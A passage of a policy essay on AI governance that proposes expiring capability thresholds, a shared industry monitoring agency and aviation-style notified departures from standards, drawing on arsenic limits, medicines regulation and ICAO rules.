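Capability thresholds are provisional in much the same way as WHO's value for arsenic, since Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on them only until risk estimates improve. Developers could make this explicit by publishing both the risk they would consider tolerable and the risk they think remains with their current safeguards. If the remaining risk were higher than the tolerable one, governments and customers would know they were accepting the difference.

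The arsenic value also shows that a provisional number can last for decades. An AI threshold would therefore need an expiry date, after which the developer or regulator would have to justify it again or replace it. This would take little effort, and it suits a technology whose tests soon go out of date.

#### Shared monitoring

A body modelled on the regional monitoring agencies would collect reports from all developers, apply common definitions and look for trends that no single company could see. It would address the problem, described by Ziosi and colleagues, that risk can build up across the whole industry while every company compares itself with its rivals. It would be useful even if it never calculated a probability, just as engineers in the Asia-Pacific region could work on faulty hand-overs without waiting for a better estimate of the risk.

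Medicines regulation may be an even closer model. Danish regulators keep monitoring a drug's effects after approving it and can revise their judgement of its risks and benefits as the data come in. This suits a product with many users and unforeseen effects. Both models depend on access to data. An agency that had to rely on what companies chose to tell it would have the same trouble as the one that received monthly returns of zero from Delhi and Hanoi.

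#### Notified departures

Under the Chicago Convention, a state that does not follow an ICAO standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ. A similar rule for AI would let companies or countries depart from a shared standard as long as they reported the differences in a common format. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy was to halt both development and release of a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, while OpenAI's was to halt only release. Behrens and Özcan found this difference by comparing the two documents, but a notice would have made it clear to anyone without that comparison.

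Notification requires no probability, but it requires a standard to depart from, and the commitments made in Seoul were too open-ended to serve as one. For notification to work, departures must also have consequences. Other countries may turn away airlines from a state with weak aviation rules, which gives that state a strong reason to limit its departures from international standards. A developer that announced a departure today would lose little except perhaps some goodwill. Governments could change that by refusing to buy from companies whose departures they consider unsafe, or by keeping those companies' models off the market.
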